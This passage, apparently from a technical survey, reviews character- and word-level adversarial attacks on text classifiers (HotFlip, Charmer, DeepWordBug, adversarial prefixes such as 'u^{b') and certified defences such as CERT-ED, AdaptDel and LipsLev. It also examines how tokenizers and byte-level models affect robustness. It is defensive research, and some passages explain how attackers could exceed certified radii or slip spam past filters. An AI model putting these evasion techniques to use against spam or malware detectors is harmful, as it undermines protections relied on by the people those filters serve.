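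Huang and colleagues could also strengthen the guarantee for one label by weakening it for the other. This suits malware detection, because malware authors want malicious files to pass as harmless and have little reason to attempt the reverse. Lowering the share of copies needed to call a file malicious raised the median radius for malicious files from about 137 bytes to as much as 582, with the same accuracy. A radius that large requires the detector to call a file malicious when only about 5% of its copies look malicious. A spam filter could use the same adjustment.

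CERT-ED deletes whole words and gives what is left to RoBERTa. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts with words missing, because ordinary classifiers do badly on such texts. This table gives the accuracy on unattacked text and the median certified radius in words. The AG News items average 38 words, while the IMDB film reviews and the emails average about 230.

| Words deleted | Largest possible radius | AG News | IMDB reviews | Spam emails |
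|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.8% | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| 80% | 3 | 93.3%, radius 2 | 89.6%, radius 1 | 97.8%, radius 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7%, radius 3 | 88.3%, radius 2 | 97.8%, radius 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8%, radius 3 | 85.6%, radius 3 | 97.8%, radius 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1%, radius 0 | 68.0%, radius 6 | 84.2%, radius 25 |

The second column gives the limit from the formula, for a classifier that labels every copy correctly. Spam detection reaches this limit at deletion rates of 80% and 90%, so a tenth of an email is usually enough to recognise it as spam. Film reviews fall well short of the limit, probably because the verdict can depend on a single word. At 99%, an AG News item has less than half a word left on average, and the classifier is guessing.

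Short texts are a particular problem because deletion can leave them empty. The review about human nature has 12 words, so a 90% deletion rate would leave 28% of its copies empty. All empty copies get the same label. If that label is "negative", no positive review of this length can score above 72%, so its radius is at most three inserted words or two edits of any kind.

A large radius can be undesirable. If "this was a good movie" had a radius of one word, the classifier would also have to label "this was a bad movie" positive, and the certificate would prove that the classifier makes an error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few word edits can reverse the meaning in sentiment analysis, whereas fake-news detection usually depends on more of the text.

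### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A fixed deletion rate leaves long texts with more words than they may need. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raised the rate with the length of the text:

p(n) = max(p_min, 1 − m/n)

where n is the number of words, m is the average number to keep and p_min is the lowest permitted rate. For IMDB with a minimum of 90%, m was 23. A review of 230 words loses 90% of them and one of 460 words loses 95%, so both keep about 23. Shorter reviews still lose 90%, since a lower rate would reduce their radius.

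An inserted word complicates the proof because it lengthens the text and raises the deletion rate, which changes the probabilities of the shortened copies. The new bound covers the worst case, in which the correct votes come from the copies whose probability drops most.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups the texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep from each text in a group. The table gives the mean radius in words, with wrongly labelled texts counting as zero.

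| Task | Fixed rate of 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of Yelp reviews | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Unreliable news | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |
| Spam emails | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |

AdaptDel+ more than doubled the radius for spam and unreliable news, and lowered accuracy by about one and three points respectively. It helped little with Yelp reviews, a task with five labels, where accuracy fell from 69% without deletion to between 56% and 59% with the three methods.

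Real attackers can also make more edits than the certificate covers. In the CERT-ED experiments, DeepWordBug could query the classifier any number of times. With 90% of words deleted, the classifier kept 56.9% accuracy on AG News, compared with 43.5% for undefended RoBERTa. On spam, the figures were 94.3% and 80.2%. Huang and colleagues did not test Charmer, and their results may overstate the classifier's robustness because they counted an attack as a failure if it took more than ten minutes, and voting slows attacks down.

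### Limiting how far one edit can move the scores

LipsLev, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed, needs no random copies. It relies on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how quickly a function can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if, for all inputs u and v,

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K |u − v|

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of several layers in sequence is at most the product of the layers' own constants, which makes Lipschitz constants useful for neural networks.

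For a text classifier, the change in the input is the edit distance. The margin g is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. If one edit can move the margin by at most G, then

safe radius = g / G, rounded down

If one edit can lower the margin by at most G = 1, a margin of 2.7 is still at least 0.7 after two edits, so the label cannot change. Computing the margin takes one run of the classifier, and the resulting certificate is deterministic.

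The difficulty is finding G. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a simple convolutional network that reads single characters. It looks up a vector for each character, slides filters five or ten characters wide along the text, adds up the outputs over all positions and computes a score for each label. For labels y and y′,

G = ‖w_y − w_y′‖ × M(K) × M(E)

M(E), the most that one edit can change the character vectors, is the larger of the longest vector's length and the greatest distance between two vectors. M(K) adds up the size of the filters' weights at each of their five or ten positions, because a character passes through every position as the filters slide along. The first factor is the size of the difference between the two labels' final weights.

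An insertion also shifts every later character, so comparing the texts position by position would make it look like a huge change. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead used the ERP distance, an existing extension of edit distance to sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, replacing one adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and shifting the later vectors adds nothing.

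Ordinary training makes G far too large for certification. On SST, one version of the network reached 87.2% accuracy with a G of 129, and LipsLev could not certify any reviews. Dividing each layer's output by its Lipschitz constant during training keeps G at or below 1. With this change, accuracy fell to 66.6%, and LipsLev certified only 7.2% of reviews against one edit.

The results on AG News were better:

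| Edits | Accuracy under Charmer | Exact worst-case accuracy | Certified by LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 74.80% | – |
| 1 | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% |
| 2 | 46.47% | Too slow to compute | 13.93% |

With one edit allowed, Charmer found nearly all the successful attacks; trying every edit lowered accuracy by only another 0.13 points. LipsLev left more than a third of the safe items uncertified because its bound allows for the worst case in every layer at once, but it took about a hundredth of a second per item. An older method, which tracks the range of values each part of the network can take, took slightly longer than trying every edit and certified only 29.10%.

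The loss of clean accuracy is the more serious problem. The character-level networks attacked in 2018 scored about 90% on unaltered AG News text, and the certifiable network makes two and a half times as many errors on it.

Longer texts were easier to certify. On a set of fake-news articles, LipsLev certified 91.33% at one edit and 75.33% at two, though Abad Rocamora and colleagues used only 50 articles. On the much shorter SST reviews, its best results were 18.69% and 1.83%.

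LipsLev does not cover transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles. The tokenizer would need its own Lipschitz constant, transformers that read single characters do poorly on some classification tasks, and the standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have modified transformers to avoid the last problem for images, but adapting that work to edit distance is not straightforward. Random deletion avoids all three because its proof treats the classifier as a black box, so CERT-ED and AdaptDel work with RoBERTa.

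### Characters, words and word pieces

Radii in different units are not directly comparable, because the same change can have a different size in each.

| Change | Characters | Words | BERT word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| "u^{b" in front of a review | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| nature → natuee | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| charming → ch rming | 1 | 2 | 2 or more |

Most of these certificates cannot cover the prefix when edits are counted in characters. LipsLev's certified accuracy at two edits was 1.83% on SST and 13.93% on AG News, and it cannot be higher at five. Random deletion would have to remove at least 87% of the characters to certify five edits. CERT-ED can in principle delete characters, but Huang and colleagues tested it only with words.

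Inserting "u^{b" counts as one edit when edits are measured in words. With 60% of words deleted, CERT-ED had a median radius of one word on IMDB and an accuracy of 93.2%, only 0.3 points below ordinary RoBERTa. At least half the reviews therefore had a certificate against "u^{b", "m&s~" or any other single string without spaces placed in front of the text, whatever its length. SST reviews are less than a tenth as long, and neither CERT-ED nor AdaptDel reports results on them. An attacker could also exceed a one-word radius by adding spaces, since "u ^ { b" counts as four words, or by inserting a phrase such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which counts as three.

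A certificate against word edits also gives one against character edits, because a single character edit changes at most two words, and changes two only when it adds or removes a space. A radius of two words therefore covers any one character edit. With 80% of words deleted, CERT-ED had a median radius of two words on AG News and mislabelled 6.7% of clean items, so at least 43% of items were both correctly labelled and certified against any one character edit. LipsLev certified 38.80% and was far less accurate on clean text. However, CERT-ED's proof is probabilistic and takes 5,000 runs of RoBERTa per item.

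CERT-ED and AdaptDel delete words before RoBERTa's tokenizer splits the text, so the deletion step treats a misspelt word as one word, however many pieces it later becomes. Word pieces would be a poor unit against typos, because a radius of two pieces would not cover even "natuee".

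## What the attacks show about learned text representations

Certificates limit what an attacker can do but do not explain why changing one letter can make a model misclassify a text. Researchers have at different times blamed the way character models give every string its own vector, the way tokenizers split misspelt words, and the shortage of misspelt text in training data.

### Every misspelling gets its own vector

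Ebrahimi and colleagues offered the earliest of these explanations when they introduced HotFlip. They changed one character in each of several words and looked for the real words whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the changed word's vector. Their news classifier built these vectors from characters, before it used any context.

| Edit | Nearest real words |
|---|---|
| past → pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor |
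| talk → taln | tall, tale, tales |
| local → loral | moral, Moral, coral |
| lowered → owered | powered, empowered, owed |
| actor → actr | act, acting, actress |

After each edit, the original word was no longer among the five nearest to the edited string. A character model must assign a vector even to "taln", and that vector may be close to an unrelated word's. Ebrahimi and colleagues argued that giving every string a vector fills the space more densely, so a small edit is more likely to change the classifier's prediction. A five-letter word has 465 possible one-character replacements using the 94 printable symbols. Each can have a different vector in a character model, while nearly all share one vector in a word-level model.

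The table is weak evidence on its own. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose words whose originals had dropped out of the top five, and did not report how often this happens. "Actr" also ended up among words with related meanings. Later layers may repair some of the damage by using the surrounding words. Eger and colleagues, for example, found that ELMo's sentence vectors stayed mostly intact when a tenth of the characters were replaced with look-alikes.

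A densely filled space does not seem to be enough to cause errors, because random edits do much less damage than chosen ones. In tests by Gao and colleagues, up to 30 random edits lowered a character-level network's accuracy on AG News from 90.0% to 82.4%, while their best method for choosing edits lowered it to 30.8%. Most edits therefore seem to be harmless, and the attacker has to find the exceptions. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because random edits did suspiciously little damage to the other classifier in the same study.

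The encodings from Jones's group are better evidence that the number of distinct inputs matters. Giving a word and most of its typos the same code kept Charmer's success rate below 1% under the old rules. But that experiment used BERT, a word-piece model, and Pruthi's group had found that such models also receive a distinct input for nearly every misspelling, so the problem is not specific to models that read characters.

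*Local Structure Matters Most* (2021) looked at which parts of the spelling a model needs. It scrambled texts in many ways and found that performance closely followed the share of neighbouring character pairs that survived. For example, "natuee" keeps three of the five pairs in "nature". The study also trained LSTMs on single characters to check whether broken vocabulary entries could explain the pattern.

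### The same letters with a different split

For a model like BERT, a typo changes both the letters and how the tokenizer splits them. Researchers can separate these effects by keeping the text the same and changing only the split.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the word "revolution". If the vocabulary contains every single letter and the longer pieces "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution", the tokenizer always returns the whole word as one piece, which is its canonical split. The word can also be split non-canonically, for example into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or into its ten letters. This vocabulary allows eight non-canonical splits of the word, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

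Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions about the letters in words, such as how many times a letter occurs. It scored 94.0% with canonical splits, but random splits of the same questions lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points. They then fine-tuned the model on randomly split questions instead. After one version of this training, with the largest number of extra splits they tried, random splits lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, and accuracy on canonical splits was as high as before.

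Searching for the most harmful splits, by repeatedly making the small change that most favoured a wrong answer, cut the ordinary model's accuracy to 6.1%. The best kind of training on random splits raised it to 69.6%, still far below the score on canonical splits. Someone who can only type text cannot carry out this attack, because the tokenizer chooses the split.

Questions about letters are also an unusually hard test, since the model can't see the individual letters in a piece such as "revolution". When Steger and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama with ten solved examples, random splits lowered its score by 13.6 points on the letter questions but by only 1.9 to 7.4 points on six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.

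*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) found similar tolerance across 20 benchmarks. Models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their performance when text was split into tokens at random, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. An unfamiliar split alone therefore does only modest damage to many large language models. Smaller classifiers such as BERT may be less tolerant, since the study found that stronger models generally kept more of their performance.

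### How models put words back together

Large models cope with strange splits partly because their early layers combine the pieces of a word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tested this with pairs of split words that end in the same piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". At the shared piece "or", it copied the output of the first layer's attention, the step that brings in information from other positions, from one word to the other. This moved the model's later representation 50.8% of the way towards the word that supplied the copy. Doing the same with pairs of ordinary words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", moved it only 6.2%.

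*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that blocking information flow between a word's characters in the early layers made the whole word harder to recover from the model's internal state, in every model and dataset tested.

Models seem to acquire this ability during training, even though they see only canonical splits. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) measured how far a different split moved the internal state at the end of a prompt, using copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training. As training progressed, the average shift shrank and levelled off in the layers they examined, except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern.

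A typo is harder for the model to resolve than a strange split. The pieces re, v, ol, ution still spell "revolution", so joining them recovers the word. But joining nat, ##ue and ##e gives "natuee", which the model must still map to "nature". This probably helps explain why typos can remain harmful in models that tolerate strange splits, although none of these studies traced both typos and strange splits through the same reassembly step.

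How the tokenizer splits altered words still matters. Khan and P found that losses rose with the number of extra tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96, though many of the edits that added more tokens also altered more characters. Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence encoders, which kept between 51% and 63% of their clean scores when 10% of characters were replaced, but 87% to 89% when 10% of words were deleted. The variation under character noise was roughly half as large among encoders that shared a tokenizer. Tokenizers therefore account for much of the difference between models, but not for all of the damage.

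### Changing only the tokenizer

Most comparisons of tokenizers are unreliable because the models also differ in their training data and design. *TokSuite* avoided this by training 14 models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture, starting weights and mix of training data, but different tokenizers. It tested them on simple questions that nearly all of them could answer, then tested them again with the wording or spelling altered. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model lost. The table's average also covers other languages and technical text.

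| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Unicode styling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 4% | 14% | 53% | 22% |
| XGLM | 10% | 12% | 11% | 22% |
| mBERT | 11% | 18% | 61% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 7% | 14% | 53% | 25% |
| Tekken | 18% | 14% | 54% | 27% |
| Mean of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 53% | 24% |

Byte-level input helped a lot with spelling errors but hardly at all with the English noise category, which included typos, spacing errors and look-alike characters. XGLM did well on Unicode styling because its tokenizer applies NFKC normalisation first.

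TokenMonster was the most robust on average, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and was learned entirely from English. *TokSuite* suggests that this is because TokenMonster limits the number of ways the same word can be tokenized. For example, many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster has one. If that is the reason, the result fits the earlier finding that fewer distinct inputs make a model harder to mislead. However, the model was somewhat less accurate on unaltered questions.

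Making the model larger helped only a little. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion.

### Strings that are rare in training

A model may also fail on unusual strings because its training data contained few of them. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which is "assembly" with an extra "s". The tokenizer splits it into "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is so rare that the model may have learned little about it. The same could be true of a character model, which can produce a vector for every string but was trained on only a tiny fraction of them.

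If rarity is the cause, training on altered text should help, and it does. Tao and colleagues trained two BERT encoders in the same way, except that half of one encoder's training pairs matched a clean sentence with a noisy copy of itself. With 10% of characters replaced, the encoder trained on noisy pairs kept 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% for the other. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on noisy film reviews, which raised its accuracy by 5 points with 10% of characters corrupted and by 19 points with 30%, with no loss on clean reviews.

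But familiarity with odd strings in general gives a model little protection against an attacker who searches for the most damaging one. Training on random character changes barely helped against HotFlip, while training on HotFlip's own edits helped much more. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on Charmer's edits, it became more resistant to those edits but not to word-level attacks. The training examples seem to need to resemble the attack, which the rarity explanation alone would not predict.

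Retraining is also an indirect test of the cause, because it may teach a classifier to rely on several words instead of one, which would help whether or not rare strings were the original problem. None of these retraining experiments included a more direct test, which would be to pretrain two models from scratch on the same text, with natural misspellings left in for one and corrected for the other, and then attack both.

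### Models that read characters or bytes

If splitting causes much of the damage, a model without a tokenizer should do better. Several pretrained models have no tokenizer. *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (2025) describes CANINE as the first such encoder. CANINE takes single characters as input and shortens the sequence before most of its layers process it. ByT5 takes bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) groups bytes into "patches" of about 4.5 bytes on average, and one version uses the uncertainty in a small language model's next-byte predictions to set where each patch begins.

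Models that read characters or bytes generally cope better with random noise than subword models do. CANINE, a character-level encoder, outperformed the subword encoders in the noise test by Tao and colleagues. *ByT5* (2021) found that its byte-level model lost less performance than mT5, a similar subword model, across a range of noise types, including noise absent from its training.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) reports one of the largest comparisons, using models with eight billion parameters. In the test, HellaSwag, a model chooses the best continuation of a short text.

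| Noise | Llama 3, 1 trillion training tokens | BLT, same training data | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Capitals with a space between all letters | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% |

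Averaged over the five kinds of noise, BLT beat the Llama model trained on the same data by about eight points. (The paper gives BLT's average as 64.3%, but the five scores average 65.1%, which fits the eight-point lead the paper reports.) Llama 3.1, which reads tokens but was trained on much more data, averaged 64.3%. A much larger training set can apparently make up for most of the tokenizer's disadvantage on this test, which supports the view that exposure matters too. BLT still lost more than 22 points when a tenth of the characters were removed.

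One reason may be that BLT combines byte vectors with vectors for sequences of three to eight bytes. Its developers found the sequence vectors vital for matching the performance of tokenised models. Replacing one byte can change up to 33 of these sequences, much as one altered letter in "natuee" affects many of ELMo's filters.

Newer byte-level models show a similar advantage. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) found that two of them clearly beat a token-based Llama 3.2 on the same five kinds of noise. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted token-based models into byte-level ones, but warned that further fine-tuning may make the converted models more sensitive to some changes.

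In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level model solved 26.2% of a set of programming problems, and 18.7% under a stricter score that requires it to handle altered versions of the problems. A token-based model solved 32.9% of the original problems, but only 14.9% under the stricter score. The largest differences came from changes to spacing and indentation, so these results are only limited evidence about misspellings.

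### Random noise and chosen edits

None of these byte-level tests used an attacker that searched for the most damaging edit. The closest result is in *Char2Subword* (2020), which replaced a multilingual BERT's table of word-piece vectors with a network that builds the vectors from characters. The DeepWordBug attack lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 39.3% for the original model and from 57.7% to 45.3% for the new one. The character-based vectors helped, but the new model still lost more than a fifth of its accuracy. DeepWordBug is also a fairly weak test because its misspellings are random.

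Older character models show how much a stronger search for damaging edits can matter. ELMo and the model attacked in HotFlip did not use word pieces, yet both failed badly against edits found by search. Removing word pieces is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust.

Byte-level input may make the attacker's work easier, because the model has a vector for each of the 256 byte values, so HotFlip's original method applies directly. Nobody appears to have published results for HotFlip or Charmer against CANINE, ByT5 or BLT, so it is unknown how much of these models' robustness would survive the attacks.

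Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared how chosen and random edits to a model's input change its internal representations, although they replaced tokens instead of characters. They used a version of HotFlip to choose replacements for up to 30% of the tokens given to GPT-2, then put random tokens in the same positions. The chosen tokens raised GPT-2's average loss from 3.9 to 11.0, and the random ones raised it to 8.5. The chosen tokens also changed the internal representations more.

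Testing more replacements made the attack stronger. When it tested only the replacement with the best gradient estimate, the loss was 8.9, little higher than with random tokens. Testing the 50 replacements with the best estimates raised the loss to about 11. Chan and colleagues did not test 50 random tokens at each position and keep the one with the highest loss, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the gradient and how much from trying more options.

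Even unoptimised typos can worsen the performance of a classifier that relies on a frozen language model, as the ELMo classifier did. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors lowered the classifier's scores by 0.55 to 12 points, depending on the measure.

### What remains unknown about "u^{b"

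No published study appears to trace "u^{b" through ELMo's layers, so any explanation of why it works is partly inference. ELMo does not use word pieces, so they cannot be the cause. Rarity may contribute, but it does not explain the choice of characters, since the equally strange "m&s~" pushes reviews toward "positive". Most likely, ELMo gives millions of unfamiliar strings different vectors, and the search found one whose vector happens to favour "negative".

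ELMo's structure would allow a fairly simple test. The prefix can affect the classifier in two ways. Its own vectors enter the classifier along with those of the review, and it changes the vectors of every later word through ELMo's left-to-right network. It doesn't change those words' character-based vectors, h₀, or their vectors from the right-to-left network.

A researcher could run ELMo on the prefix and review together, then delete the prefix's vectors before they reach the classifier. If accuracy on positive reviews stayed near 51.5%, the prefix would be damaging ELMo's representation of the review. If accuracy returned to about 89%, the classifier would be reacting mainly to the vectors of "u^{b". In the first case, restoring the clean h₁ and h₂ one at a time would show which layer's output is damaged.
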